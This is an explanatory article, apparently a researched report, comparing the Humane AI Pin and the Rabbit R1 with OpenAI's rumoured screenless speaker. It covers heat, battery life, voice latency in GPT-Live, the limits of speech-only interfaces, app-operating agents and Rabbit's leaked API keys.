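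Nearly all the electricity a small computer uses turns into heat, which has to escape through its surface. Without a fan, the computer loses heat roughly in proportion to its exposed area and to how much warmer it is than the air. The AI Pin had very little area, with a footprint that Wong compared to the camera bump on an iPhone 15 Pro. Humane packed a phone processor, a laser projector, a camera, a mobile radio and a battery into it with almost no air between them. Behind the pin was a second battery, then the wearer's warm body. Wong felt the heat less when he wore the pin on a jacket over another layer, but the extra layer protected his skin without cooling the pin.

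The mobile connection made this worse. The AI Pin did not link to a phone and relied on its own connection to T-Mobile's network. Humane's Bethany Bongiorno told Pierce that the warmth could come from heavy use or a bad signal. A mobile radio transmits at higher power when the mast is far away or a building is in the way, which drains the battery and produces more heat. Bongiorno also told Wong that a poor signal could lead to bad answers or none at all. Wearers could therefore expect the pin to be slower, hotter and less reliable in places with poor signal, such as a basement bar, even with a better language model.

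Humane also recalled the pin's charging case, a pocket-sized container with its own lithium polymer battery, on 31 October 2024 because the battery could overheat and start a fire. The recall covered about 10,500 cases, according to CPSC's *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Humane had received one report of a case overheating and melting while charging, with no injuries or property damage. The notice covers no other Humane product, so the recall is not evidence that the pin itself was a fire risk. In June 2025, with Humane out of business, the regulator updated the notice to say that owners could no longer get a remedy and should stop using the case and dispose of it.

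### Hours of battery life

Reviewers reported very different battery lives, partly because they used the devices differently. The AI Pin came with two "boosters", Humane's name for the batteries that sat inside the shirt. ZDNET's *I tested the AI gadget that got the internet buzzing* gives the shortest battery life for the R1.

| Device | Source | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Pin | Wong | Pin alone | 4 to 5 hours |
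| AI Pin | Wong | Pin with one booster | Up to 8 or 9 hours |
| AI Pin | Pierce, quoted by Siegler | Pin with one booster, untouched in a backpack | Empty in 5 hours |
| AI Pin | Stein, quoted by ZDNET | Everyday use, swapping boosters | Most of a day |
| R1 | ZDNET | One day's use, before the first updates | About 3 hours |
| R1 | Gizmodo | General use | 5 to 6 hours |
| R1 | Digital Trends | Light use, Wi-Fi only, before the 30 April update | 6% left after about 9 hours |
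| R1 | Digital Trends | A day after that update | 45% left after 8 hours |

Pierce's backpack test and ZDNET's experience with the R1 suggest that both devices used a lot of power while idle. ZDNET's reviewer saw the R1 lose 10% to 15% of its charge in half an hour on standby. At that rate, an untouched R1 would run out in three to five hours, about as fast as when the reviewer was using it. A well-designed device powers down most of its parts when idle, so the drain was largely a software fault that Rabbit could fix. Maring's figures show the R1 losing about 10% an hour before the 30 April update and about 7% an hour afterwards.

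Software could not increase the R1's battery capacity, which was 1,000 milliamp-hours. Phones of the time commonly had three to five times as much. A larger battery would have made the R1 heavier and thicker, and owners were already carrying a phone. In November, Android Authority still thought the R1's battery life wasn't great.

The speaker that Bloomberg's sources describe avoids some of these problems. By a rough calculation, a ring the size of a hockey puck has about 120 square centimetres of surface, compared with about 20 for the outer face of the AI Pin. It could therefore shed several times as much heat at the same surface temperature, and a metal casing would help spread that heat. It also has room for a larger battery, and connecting over home Wi-Fi takes less power than reaching a distant mobile mast, although the speaker will presumably go offline whenever the household's internet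 fails.

But the speaker would also have to power a loudspeaker, cameras and motors. Writing about OpenAI's plans in 2025, Siegler took some comfort from the lack of a screen, which he called the part that always draws the most power. The AI Pin is a reason for caution, because it had no conventional screen either and its battery still ran down in hours.

### Listening and speaking at the same time

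The technology has changed most in speed since 2024. OpenAI's original ChatGPT Voice used the same kind of chain as the gadgets, passing each request through a transcription model, a language model and a speech-synthesis model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls the results "slow and stilted". Advanced Voice Mode later handled sound directly in a single model, which removed the handoffs and kept information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice.

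The single model still could not start until a smaller model, called a turn detector, used silence to determine that the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this never worked well, because the assistant cut the user off if the detector triggered too early and the reply felt sluggish if it triggered too late. The AI Pin and the R1 had avoided this problem by making people press something.

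GPT-Live removes the detector from the audio path. Sound flows into and out of the model continuously, and many times a second the model determines whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. People also begin planning a reply while the other person is still talking. They could not otherwise answer within 200 milliseconds, because finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. A full-duplex model can use the same method, but a chain of models that starts only after the user has finished cannot.

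Uberti and Malkani, two of the engineers who worked on the system, describe many smaller reductions in delay. Setting up the audio connection used to take six round trips between the user's device and the server, and now takes one. After they rewrote the software that delivers the sound, 95% of the pieces of audio arrived in the time it had previously taken for half to arrive. They write that the system responds in under a second as a result.

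Software cannot remove all of the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes at least 100 milliseconds, half the typical gap between speakers in human conversation. After tests on real calls showed that sending a conversation to a distant data centre slowed it at several points, developers began placing the models closer to users.

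The "under a second" figure is not directly comparable with the AI Pin's six seconds, because the reviewers were waiting for facts such as a forecast or a share index, which GPT-Live does not look up itself. It hands any question that needs a search or careful reasoning to a second, more capable model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps talking until the result comes back. The engineers prepare the second model at the start of each conversation to save time, but they concede that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". GPT-Live has therefore fixed the silence that made Rashid repeat herself, but how long an owner will wait for the forecast still depends on the search and the second model.

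OpenAI has published stronger evidence about interruptions. Its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than the earlier GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a voice system handles pauses, interruptions and short acknowledgements such as "mhm". It also includes a result from Speak, a language-learning company, whose tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often with GPT-Live-1 than with earlier turn-based systems. Language learners are a demanding test because they pause mid-sentence to search for words, and a detector that relies on silence treats each pause as the end of the speaker's turn.

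The same task is harder for a smart speaker in a kitchen. Because it has no button to press, it must distinguish speech directed at it from the television or two people discussing dinner. OpenAI's tests include background speech and remarks meant for someone else, and the company says GPT-Live is better than its predecessors at focusing on the user's voice. But most GPT-Live users start a conversation by tapping a phone that is close to their mouth.

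According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the model accepts sound and text but not images or video. Bloomberg's sources expect the speaker to use a more advanced version, which may accept images. If it doesn't, the speaker will have to send pictures from its camera to a different model, and questions about what is in the room will take longer to answer, as they did on the AI Pin.

### Computing capacity

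In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Ive were working on a palm-sized device without a screen that people could keep on a desk or carry around, and that several unsolved problems could delay it. The problems were the assistant's personality, privacy, and finding enough computing power to run OpenAI's models on a mass-market product. Siegler's *OpenAI's Digital Assistant Device* quotes much of the report. A person close to Ive told the newspaper that Amazon and Google had the computing power for their home assistants, whereas OpenAI was "struggling to get enough compute for ChatGPT, let alone an AI device". Another source thought the problems were a normal part of developing a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's always-on AI device is plagued by various issues* (2025).

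In a February court filing, OpenAI confirmed the delay that those sources had warned about, but it is unclear whether computing power was the reason. Part of the personality problem was getting the assistant to speak only when it had something useful to add and to recognise when a conversation was over. GPT-Live is much better at timing, but judging whether an unprompted remark is welcome is a different skill, which Full Duplex Bench does not test.

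OpenAI's capacity has evidently grown. In July 2026 it began releasing GPT-Live to ChatGPT users worldwide, with a smaller version for free users, when more than 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. Live conversation uses a lot of capacity because the connection stays open and carries sound even when nobody is speaking. Before the launch, Uberti and Malkani's team ran the new system silently alongside the old one on a growing share of real calls. A supporting component reached its limit sooner than they had estimated, so requests piled up and the delays compounded. A shortage of capacity can therefore slow down a fast assistant, most likely when many households are talking at once.

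OpenAI charges other companies $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1, not counting the second model that does the searching and reasoning. At that rate, a household that talked to its speaker for half an hour a day would use $45 worth of service a month, nearly twice the price of Humane's subscription, and the total would exceed a $400 purchase price within nine months. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and it could ask owners to subscribe.

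One of the Financial Times' sources also said that the device would be "always on" and would not wait for a wake word such as "Alexa". Staying connected to GPT-Live for 16 waking hours would cost $48 a day at the same rate. The speaker will almost certainly have to do some of the listening on its own processor and connect to the servers only when it detects that someone is talking to it. That would save OpenAI money and spare the battery, but if the speaker failed to detect a question, it would not send it to GPT-Live.

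## What speech can and cannot do without a screen

People can speak faster than they can type on a phone, but listening is slower than reading, and spoken information is much harder to search. GPT-Live has shortened the silence before an answer, but the owner of a speaker still has to listen to the whole answer. The AI Pin and the R1 each had a small display that partly made up for these limits. OpenAI's device reportedly has none, so it will come much closer to being voice-only.

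### Talking instead of typing

In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues compared the speed of dictating and typing on an iPhone. At Stanford University, they had 24 native English speakers and 24 native Mandarin speakers, all students, copy short phrases in their own language. Each student typed 50 phrases on the phone's built-in keyboard, with autocorrect on, and dictated another 50 to a speech recogniser made by the Chinese company Baidu. The English speakers averaged 153 words a minute by voice and 52 by keyboard, and the Mandarin speakers averaged 123 and 43. At the English speeds, a 30-word message takes about 12 seconds to dictate and 35 seconds to type.

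The researchers wanted to find an upper limit, so they made the task easy. The students sat in a quiet room with a fast network and copied phrases written by someone else. People who compose their own messages have to stop and think, and their "ums" can cause recognition errors. Two of the five researchers worked for Baidu at the time, but a threefold difference is too large to be explained by a favourable choice of test.

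The students could also see what the recogniser had written, and most used the keyboard to fix its mistakes. The English speakers' finished text had errors in 0.55% of characters or words when they dictated, against 0.35% when they typed. So the figure of 153 words a minute is for dictation with a screen and a keyboard. Someone dictating to a screenless device can talk just as fast, but cannot read the text before sending it.

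### Listening instead of reading

Suppose someone asks where to eat nearby and the assistant describes eight restaurants in 25 words each, for a total of 200 words. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. He also gives 140 to 180 words a minute as the usual pace of audiobooks, so 150 is a reasonable speed for an assistant that needs to be understood.

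| How the answer reaches the user | Words a minute | Time for 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at an unhurried audiobook pace | 150 | 80 seconds |
| Speech at the average rate of reading aloud | 183 | 66 seconds |
| Silent reading | 238 | 50 seconds |
| Speech at 275 words a minute | 275 | 44 seconds |

The last row is there because an assistant can talk faster than a person normally does. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several studies have found that people still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, which is faster than the average reader reads. But Brysbaert cites an experiment in which any increase in speed made listeners understand less of a formal lecture, and another study that put the ideal rate for dense radio news at 170 words a minute. OpenAI also wants its device to be pleasant company, and few people would enjoy listening to it talk at 275 words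 a minute.

Even at that speed, a listener cannot skip to the relevant details as a reader can. A reader who only cares about price can look for it in each description and ignore the rest, which takes about ten seconds if that means reading five words per restaurant. At 150 words a minute, a listener waits 70 seconds for the eighth restaurant. Brysbaert points out that listeners also have little control over the pace and cannot go back to something they misunderstood, while readers can do both. To compare the second restaurant with the seventh, the listener has to remember the second for 40 seconds or ask to hear it again.

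Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of Applications, made a similar point in *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences*. She wrote that people choosing a restaurant want "photos and side-by-side specs", not just a report on their options.

A good assistant would suggest a few restaurants rather than recite eight. It might know that its owner hates driving and ate Italian food yesterday, and describe only two, which takes 20 seconds. Better models should help a lot with this, because deciding what to leave out requires some understanding of the person asking. OpenAI's device would reportedly learn about its owner from emails and earlier conversations. But the owner has to trust the selection. The six rejected restaurants would still be further down the list on a phone, while the owner of a screenless device hears about them only by asking, and may not realise there is anything to ask about.

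### Finding out what the device can do

A phone's icons and menus show its owner what it can do. A screenless speaker has neither, so people may never try some of its functions, or may ask for things it cannot do.

*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a month-long study in people's homes. In the third week, the researchers made ChatGPT available through participants' Alexa speakers as a "skill", an add-on that the user has to open before talking to it. Only four participants used it, mostly around the day it arrived. One who didn't use it called skills "too complicated, too cumbersome" and disliked the idea of an artificial conversation. Another participant got much better at talking to ChatGPT with practice, so the barrier was partly the extra step and partly unfamiliarity. OpenAI's device should remove the extra step, since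 conversation will be the normal way to use it.

People explore more when they expect a system to have wide abilities. In *Human and LLM-Based Voice Assistant Interaction* (2024), researchers told participants at the start that a large language model powered the voice assistant helping them cook. This prompted participants to test its limits and ask about things unrelated to cooking. Buyers of a ChatGPT speaker will also know what powers it, but a volunteer in an experiment has more reason to play with a new assistant than a parent making dinner does.

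Language models have made the second problem harder to notice. Older assistants usually said when they did not recognise a request, which was annoying but showed users their limits. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) describes a newer, voice-first system for exploring diagrams of networks, such as friendships between students. The system was generally reliable at its intended tasks, but it occasionally turned a vague command into the nearest available action, or asked for clarification when the question was clear ("which student has the most friends"). The researchers expect better prompts to close many of these gaps. They were more worried about requests that ran without an error but did not do what the user had asked, because the result could still look correct. They concluded that such an interface "will answer confidently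 beyond its capabilities".

Users of that system had a diagram to check. Someone who asks a speaker to move Thursday's dentist appointment hears only that it is done. A stronger model will wrongly confirm a change less often, but the owner will still need another way to catch the errors, most obviously by opening the calendar on a phone.

### Putting mistakes right

Correcting a machine by voice used to be miserable. Ruan and colleagues cite research from 1999 in which speech recognition got people's corrections wrong, so they had to correct those too. Large language models have eased this problem more than any other in this section. They can usually connect "no, the other one" to something said two sentences ago, and users don't have to remember a special command.

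*Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a long-running case study of a person with Down syndrome, supports this. Some breakdowns happened because the user expected Alexa to remember their conversation, and it could not. The researchers think assistants built on language models could prevent many of them by keeping track of what has been said. Their proposal is based on one person's experience with an older assistant, but GPT-Live already does most of what they ask for.

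However, people can only correct mistakes they notice. If the device writes "Catherine" in a message to someone called Katharine, reading the message back will not reveal the error, because the two names sound the same. Reading back also doubles the time a message takes, since 30 words at 150 words a minute take 12 seconds to dictate and another 12 to hear. The device could check spellings against its owner's contacts, which would catch errors in friends' names but not in the names of streets, or of companies the owner has never written to.

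### Maps and pictures

Some answers lose too much when an assistant puts them into words. Speech works well for directions, because a driver needs the turns one at a time. It works badly for explaining where eight restaurants are in relation to each other, because there are 28 distances between them, which a map shows all at once. A better model can write a better description of a photograph, but someone choosing a sofa would still need to see the picture.

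OpenAI has been adding more visual material to ChatGPT while developing a device that cannot show any of it. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT layout blends audio, text and maps in one view* describes how OpenAI merged voice conversations into the ordinary chat window, so that people talking to ChatGPT also see maps, images and a scrollable transcript. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT With Top Stories & More Visual Knowledge Panels* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that answers were now "more visual and easier to scan". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record a much bigger change on 7 October, when GPT-6 arrived with Intelligent UI, a feature that lets ChatGPT answer with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons, or small tools such as a calculator or a bill splitter.

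The free ChatGPT app can therefore show its user things that a speaker costing $300 or more could only describe. Intelligent UI still uses plain text when that works best, and short text is usually easy to read aloud. But OpenAI evidently believes that many everyday questions need more than words, and its speaker will have to answer those questions too.

### Noise and other people

Background noise used to make speech recognition unreliable. Ruan and colleagues mention an older study of people entering data on the move, in which the recogniser got 33% to 44% of the input wrong, partly because of noise. Modern recognisers are far better, but they don't help a person standing next to an extractor fan hear the reply. That person could still read it on a screen.

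Having other people nearby is a bigger obstacle, and a model can do less about it. In *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to wear Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses for at least six hours a day for a week and log what happened. The participants were researchers, software engineers and students, who might be expected to feel at ease with a new gadget, but they avoided talking to the glasses in libraries, lectures and offices, even when they wanted help. One wanted to look something up in class but "just couldn't without disturbing everyone". Several got tired of repeating the wake phrase, "Hey Meta", and tapped the side of the glasses to start the assistant instead. Participants also felt that people stared when the light on the glasses blinked.

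The same team then built an assistant that lets people say less. It remembers what its wearer asked before, along with the place, the time and what they were doing. On the way to work, the wearer can say "bus?" instead of asking when the next M11 will arrive. If the request is routine enough, they can press a button and say nothing. Kim and colleagues tested the system in a laboratory and in crowded public places, and reported that it saved effort without much loss of accuracy. It works because many requests are repeats. New questions still need a full sentence, and people presumably want a clever assistant mostly for those.

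AI Pin wearers had to talk to a device on their clothes in front of strangers. OpenAI's speaker would mostly avoid this because it stays at home, but people may not want to speak aloud there either, such as when a baby is asleep, a partner is on a call, or a flatmate might overhear a question about a medical symptom. The speaker would also read its replies to everyone in the room, whereas a phone shows them only to the person holding it. Those replies could include private messages, since the speaker would reportedly have access to its owner's emails.

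### The projector, the wheel and the small screen

Humane sold the AI Pin as an escape from screens, but it had good reasons to include a projector, which in theory addressed several limits of speech. Wearers could read a message on their palm without the pin announcing it to everyone nearby, and they could move through menus silently with hand gestures.

The Humane AI Pin's projector was awkward to use. Reviewers in 2024 found its green text hard to read in bright daylight, a serious weakness in a device people wear outdoors. Wearers also had to hold a hand still in front of their chest to see the text, and a few lines of it could not replace a map or a photograph.

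Rabbit used an ordinary screen, which was easier to read but hard to control. At launch, owners had to move through the R1's menus one item at a time with the scroll wheel. Reviewers understandably complained, since they were used to tapping what they wanted on a phone. Rabbit later responded with rabbitOS 2, a redesign that shows the R1's functions as a stack of cards owners can swipe through, much as on a phone.

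Humane and Rabbit wanted people to talk to their products, but both still accepted the cost and power demands of a display, which is good evidence that their designers did not think speech was enough by itself. This evidence applies less strongly to OpenAI, because Humane and Rabbit made that choice before full-duplex voice models existed, and their products had to work in the street, where people need maps and privacy more than they do in their kitchens. It also does not show that a display helps to sell such a device, since buyers rejected both products.

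### Lights, moving parts, a camera and perhaps a phone

OpenAI's device would reportedly use lights and motion where its predecessors used text. These signals would show the owner what the device is doing but would not convey any of its answer.

If a light had stayed on while the R1 was working, Dua Rashid of Gizmodo would have known to wait instead of repeating her question. Sound can do this too, and in October OpenAI gave GPT-Live a wider range of short phrases to signal that it is searching. A light doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can show very little. With eight colours, it could indicate one of eight things, and the owner would have to remember what each colour meant.

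Movement might be better at showing attention. If part of the speaker turned towards one of three people in a room, they would all know whom it was answering without learning a code. OpenAI's device reportedly has parts that move by themselves and make it seem alive, but nobody has reported that they will turn towards people. Intuition Robotics' ElliQ, a companion for older people, also moves as it talks, and it comes with a touchscreen beside it. According to The Next Web, Apple has been working on a home device with a square seven-inch display, and on a version with a robotic arm that repositions the display as the user talks. Both companies seem to regard movement as something to add to a screen.

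The camera would help with input. Its owner could hold up a jar and ask whether the contents were still safe to eat, without describing the jar or reading out the label. It might also let the speaker check who else was in the room before reading out a private email. But a camera cannot display anything, so it does not help with the restaurants.

OpenAI already has most of what it would need for the speaker to send a map or a list to its owner's phone. In September it introduced "dots", AI agents that keep working on a task between conversations, and since late October some American subscribers have been able to exchange text messages with theirs. A speaker could recommend two restaurants aloud and text the other six with a map. Reports on the device do not mention such a link, but it would be better than 80 seconds of talking. Tony Fadell thinks the phone is the better way to receive information,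 which is hard to dispute for anything longer than a few sentences.

### The case for leaving the screen out

Ive and Altman said early on that they did not want to build a device with a screen, according to MacRumors. Altman's main reason is distraction. He compared using today's devices to walking through Times Square, with "flashing lights in my face", and said that using OpenAI's device would feel more like sitting in a cabin by a lake (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*).

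Altman's cabin comparison has a sensible argument behind it. Someone who picks up a phone to set a timer also sees four notifications and may still be holding it ten minutes later. A speaker can set the timer without showing them anything else. Even if it handled only short, frequent requests and left tasks like choosing a restaurant to the phone, it could remove many of the reasons people pick up their phones. However, Altman gave no measurements to support his claim, and how much calmer people would feel depends on whether they leave their phones alone.

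It also depends on how often the speaker talks without being asked. OpenAI wants it to volunteer information, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it is meant to learn when to filter things out and when to ask for its owner's input. If it does this badly, it will be more intrusive than a phone. A notification on a silenced phone can wait until its owner wants to look, but a spoken remark interrupts everyone within earshot, and this device would also have lights and moving parts.

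Speech also suits people whose hands or eyes are busy. A cook with dough on both hands might prefer to hear a unit conversion, since the answer is a single number that takes about a second to say. Simo, however, wrote that people want to see unit conversions and sports scores at a glance, and mentioned that her husband often checks both in the kitchen.

Some people find speech easier to use than a screen. The participant in *Interacting with Alexa* had given up on a tablet because its graphical interface was too hard to use, but could get music, information and entertainment by asking Alexa. We can't tell from one case how common this is, although many blind people also have little use for a display. Companies that build a screen into a voice assistant can leave some functions on the screen and assume everyone will find them. OpenAI will have to make nearly everything on its device work by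 speech, unless it moves the awkward parts, such as setup and privacy settings, into a phone app.

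## Carrying out tasks, and competing with the phone

Humane and Rabbit also promised that their products would carry out tasks. Humane's AI Pin had no apps to install, and its software would choose the right service for each request. Rabbit proposed software that would operate existing apps. Two months before the R1 shipped, Michigan Public (2024) described this "large action model" as a system that learns how people use websites and apps and copies their actions after a spoken request, such as one to book a family holiday.

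This was an ambitious idea. Assistants like Siri can usually use only services whose owners have built a connection for outside software. Software that can click through an ordinary website like a customer doesn't need that connection, so in principle it could use any service on its first day.

### Ordering lunch on an R1

To order food through the R1, an owner first had to open Rabbit's web portal, Rabbithole, on a computer, because the portal did not work on phones. Choosing the food-delivery service DoorDash opened its real website in a virtual browser inside the portal. The owner logged in there with their normal DoorDash password, which allowed Rabbit's software to use the account later. David Pierce of The Verge found the process "icky and insecure", although Rabbit said it protected customers' credentials.

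After that, the owner held down the R1's button and named a restaurant. Software on Rabbit's servers opened DoorDash, found the restaurant and sent part of its menu to the R1's screen. The owner picked a dish with the scroll wheel and confirmed it with the button.

Android Authority's reviewer ordered from a Vietnamese restaurant this way and was "thoroughly shocked" when it worked the first time. The menu took about a minute and a half to load and offered about five choices. The reviewer could not select a payment method and had to trust the R1's choice. The sandwich was delicious, but many other reviewers they knew had never received a meal. Pierce got nothing either. Each time he asked for food, the R1 warned him that DoorDash might take a while to load, then reported a problem a second later. Uber failed too, sometimes after he had spoken both addresses in full.

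Dua Rashid's DoorDash order went through, but she wrote in Gizmodo that the R1 was the last device she would use for DoorDash because she likes to browse many options on a six-inch screen. When she first tried Uber, the R1 got both the pick-up point and the destination wrong.

Fortune (2024) reported that the R1 worked with only four services at launch: DoorDash, Uber, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney. Pierce never got into Midjourney because its login page misidentified Rabbit's browser as a bot. When he asked for his Spotify playlist "Discover Weekly", the R1 played a song called "Can You Discover?", although the playlist is the first result when you search for its name in Spotify itself.

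Pierce concluded that there was "basically no evidence" of a large action model in the R1. He noted that Rabbit used off-the-shelf automation software for part of the work. Such software follows a script an engineer wrote for one site, which might click the search box, type a name and press the first result. The script can work well until the site changes its layout, and each new site needs a new one. Relying on scripts would explain why the R1 supported only a few services, which would be surprising if Rabbit already had a model that could learn any website.

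Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's founder, later blamed some of the disappointment on inflated expectations. He told Tom's Guide's *What’s next for Rabbit?* (2025) that Rabbit had advertised four things the agent could do, and that people immediately asked it to order Coke from Amazon. That is a weak defence, given that Rabbit had been talking about family holidays. Rabbit was franker when it announced rabbitOS 2, admitting to "a big gap" between what users expected and the original software.

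### The basics, and the Android app

The missing basic functions were more embarrassing than the failed taxi rides. According to Android Authority, the R1 could not send texts, set alarms or timers, or make video calls. The AI Pin also shipped without a timer and worked with only one music service, Tidal. Timers are easy to program, but phones come with dozens of small functions like this, and a start-up that wants people to leave their phones in their pockets has to rebuild each one. Humane and Rabbit had concentrated on harder tasks that people do less often.

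In April 2024, days after R1 deliveries began, Android Authority's *Rabbit R1, a thing that should just be an app* (2024) showed how little of the R1 depended on its hardware. The site's staff obtained the R1's main program and installed it on a Pixel 6a, a mid-range Google phone, where the volume button replaced the talk button. They created a Rabbit account, asked a question and got an answer. They did not try Spotify or the camera, and expected some functions to fail because the program lacked permissions it had on a real R1.

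Lyu replied that the R1 "is not an Android app". He said that its operating system and large action model ran on Rabbit's servers and that Rabbit had customised the version of Android underneath. Android Authority's review disputed the last point, reporting that the R1 ran Android 13 and not a special version. Lyu was right that most of the work happened in the cloud, but this helps his critics, because a server can take requests from a phone as easily as from an R1. The test does not prove that a Rabbit app would have been equally convenient. R1 owners could press one button and start talking without unlocking anything, though they paid $199 for the device and had another battery to charge.

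### Rabbit's keys

Rabbit's software logs in as its customers, so the company had to keep secrets safe, but it failed to do so. In June 2024 a group of hackers and developers called Rabbitude revealed that Rabbit had written several API keys directly into its code. An API key is a password that one company's software uses to get into another company's service. Android Authority (2024) reported that the group had gained access to the code on 16 May and found keys for Google Maps, the review site Yelp and two text-to-speech services.

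The key for ElevenLabs, one of the speech services, was the most serious. Anyone with it could read every reply R1s had ever spoken, according to Rabbitude, and could also change the voices or crash the R1's software, as Digital Trends explained. The group also proved it had access to Rabbit's email system by writing to the news site 404 Media from Rabbit's internal addresses. When Rabbit cancelled the ElevenLabs key, R1s stopped working properly for a while. Rabbit then went through the rest of its code and found more badly stored secrets.

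Rabbit later blamed an employee for leaking the code. But one of the researchers told 404 Media that the main problem was that the keys were in the code at all, which seems right. The keys that reporters described were not for customers' DoorDash or Uber accounts, so the episode does not show that anyone could have ordered food at an owner's expense. But customers had given their logins to the same company, and an assistant's replies can also be private.

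### Two years of updates

Rabbit kept working on the large action model. In autumn 2024 it released LAM Playground, which it called a general agent for the web. Android Authority asked it to find a blue phone case on Amazon. The agent opened a case that did not come in blue and would not look at another. In November Rabbit added "teach mode", which let owners describe a task step by step on a computer and then run it from the R1. Fortune (2024) reported that Rabbit had issued more than 20 updates by then. The following February Rabbit demonstrated an agent that could operate Android apps. According to eWeek's *Rabbit's New Android AI Agent Shows Promise* (2025), the engineers typed their requests on a laptop and the agent carried them out on a tablet, so the demonstration did not need an R1.

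rabbitOS 2, released in September 2025, also let owners make small apps by describing them. In Engadget's *Rabbit plots its redemption arc*, a reporter made a working guitar tuner in about five minutes and enjoyed it, but noted that countless tuning apps already exist. The agent that wrote these apps cost $30 for three tasks or $70 a month for 30 tasks. Lyu said the biggest barrier for the R1 was that "no one wants to carry around two devices".

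A few weeks later, Tom's Guide revealed that Rabbit had not paid several staff since July and that three of its 26 employees were on strike. Lyu blamed a failed plan to sell the R1 in India and promised to pay everyone once new investment arrived.

Rabbit's *first major update of 2026* (2026) announced that the company had secured the money. It also introduced DLAM, an agent that operates a Windows or Mac computer when the owner connects an R1 by cable. One example was adding a 12-pack of Diet Coke to an Amazon basket, almost the same task that had disappointed people in 2024. Rabbit conceded that the agent was too slow and still made mistakes.

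In September 2026 Rabbit released OS3, which can control up to five of a customer's machines from the cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Rabbit's new OS lives in the cloud and borrows your laptop*, explains that customers can send it requests from a website, by text message, through Telegram or from an R1. Customers therefore no longer need an R1 to use Rabbit's own agent. Rabbit plans to give its next gadget, a portable computer for programmers, a mechanical keyboard and, in the company's words, "a really good screen". This is a clear retreat from the original plan, though it may well be the right decision for a small company that needs customers.

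### When a second device is worth having

Several commentators dismissed OpenAI's device in 2026 because people already own phones. They argue that people will keep using a second device only if it does something their phone cannot, or makes a frequent task much easier. Critics add that AI gadgets do neither. This last claim needs evidence, because whether it is true depends on the task.

Setting a timer is the easiest test. A phone can do it by voice, so a second device has to take less effort, and neither the AI Pin nor the R1 could set a timer at launch. A speaker that is always on the kitchen counter can be easier to use than a phone when the phone is in a coat in the hall or the user's hands are covered in flour. But it might save only five seconds each time. Someone who set three timers a day for three years would save about four and a half hours, which works out at $77 an hour for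 a $350 speaker. Cheaper speakers set timers just as quickly, so OpenAI's would have to justify its price in other ways.

Ordering dinner gives a more mixed result. "Get us the usual from the Thai place" takes three seconds to say and could save a couple of minutes of tapping, if the software is reliable. Choosing from an unfamiliar menu is harder by voice. Reading out 60 dishes, at five words each, takes two minutes, without any prices or photographs. The R1 avoided this by showing about five dishes, which is little improvement on DoorDash's own app. A speaker would be best at repeat orders, though people can also make those on a phone, by voice or with a few taps.

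The R1 had a swivelling camera so that users could ask about objects in view. When Pierce showed it a Dorito, it identified the chip as a taco, even though he had just shown it the bag. It did better with the monuments on the National Mall in Washington. Current models are much better at recognising objects, but they also run on phones, which people can easily take to whatever they want to ask about. The owner of OpenAI's speaker would have to bring the object to the camera or, for something fixed such as a boiler, carry the speaker to it.

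The camera's one real advantage over a phone in a pocket is that it can see the room when nobody has asked a question. The device could warn its owner that a pan is boiling over. A phone can't do that unless its owner props it up on the counter, so this task passes the first half of the test. But it also requires people to accept a camera watching their kitchen.

### Agents that finish the job

The R1 failed at many of its tasks because the software of 2024 was not capable enough, but such software has improved greatly since. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, came out in the same month as the R1. At the time, the best AI model completed 12% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a revised version of the benchmark, and the company has released several stronger models since.

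Errors build up over a long task, as they do across the stages of a voice assistant. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct itself will finish a 30-step task 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 74% of the time. Newer agents can detect that a step has failed and try something else, which the 2024 agent that searched for a phone case could not do.

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each of OpenAI's dots runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, whereas Rabbit had four services.

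Better agents make OpenAI's speaker more useful, but they do the same for the phone, since anyone with a dot can already reach it through ChatGPT. They therefore address the complaint that AI gadgets do not work, but not the complaint that an app would do. Agents may still help the speaker by reducing how much the owner has to do. When an agent needs twenty minutes to rearrange a trip, its owner does not have to watch, and is involved only for a sentence at the start and another at the end, both of which suit speech. The R1, by contrast, made its owners wait for a menu and then scroll.

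### What phone makers control

Supporters of dedicated hardware also argue that an app can never be as good an assistant as the phone's own. Apple and Google decide what an app may do in the background, which button starts it and whether it can see what is happening in other apps. Forlini and Herrera cite the limits of mobile operating systems as one reason technology companies are experimenting with new devices. Anshel Sag, the analyst they interviewed, thought OpenAI had little choice but to make hardware, because owning the device brings "more control over the user experience".

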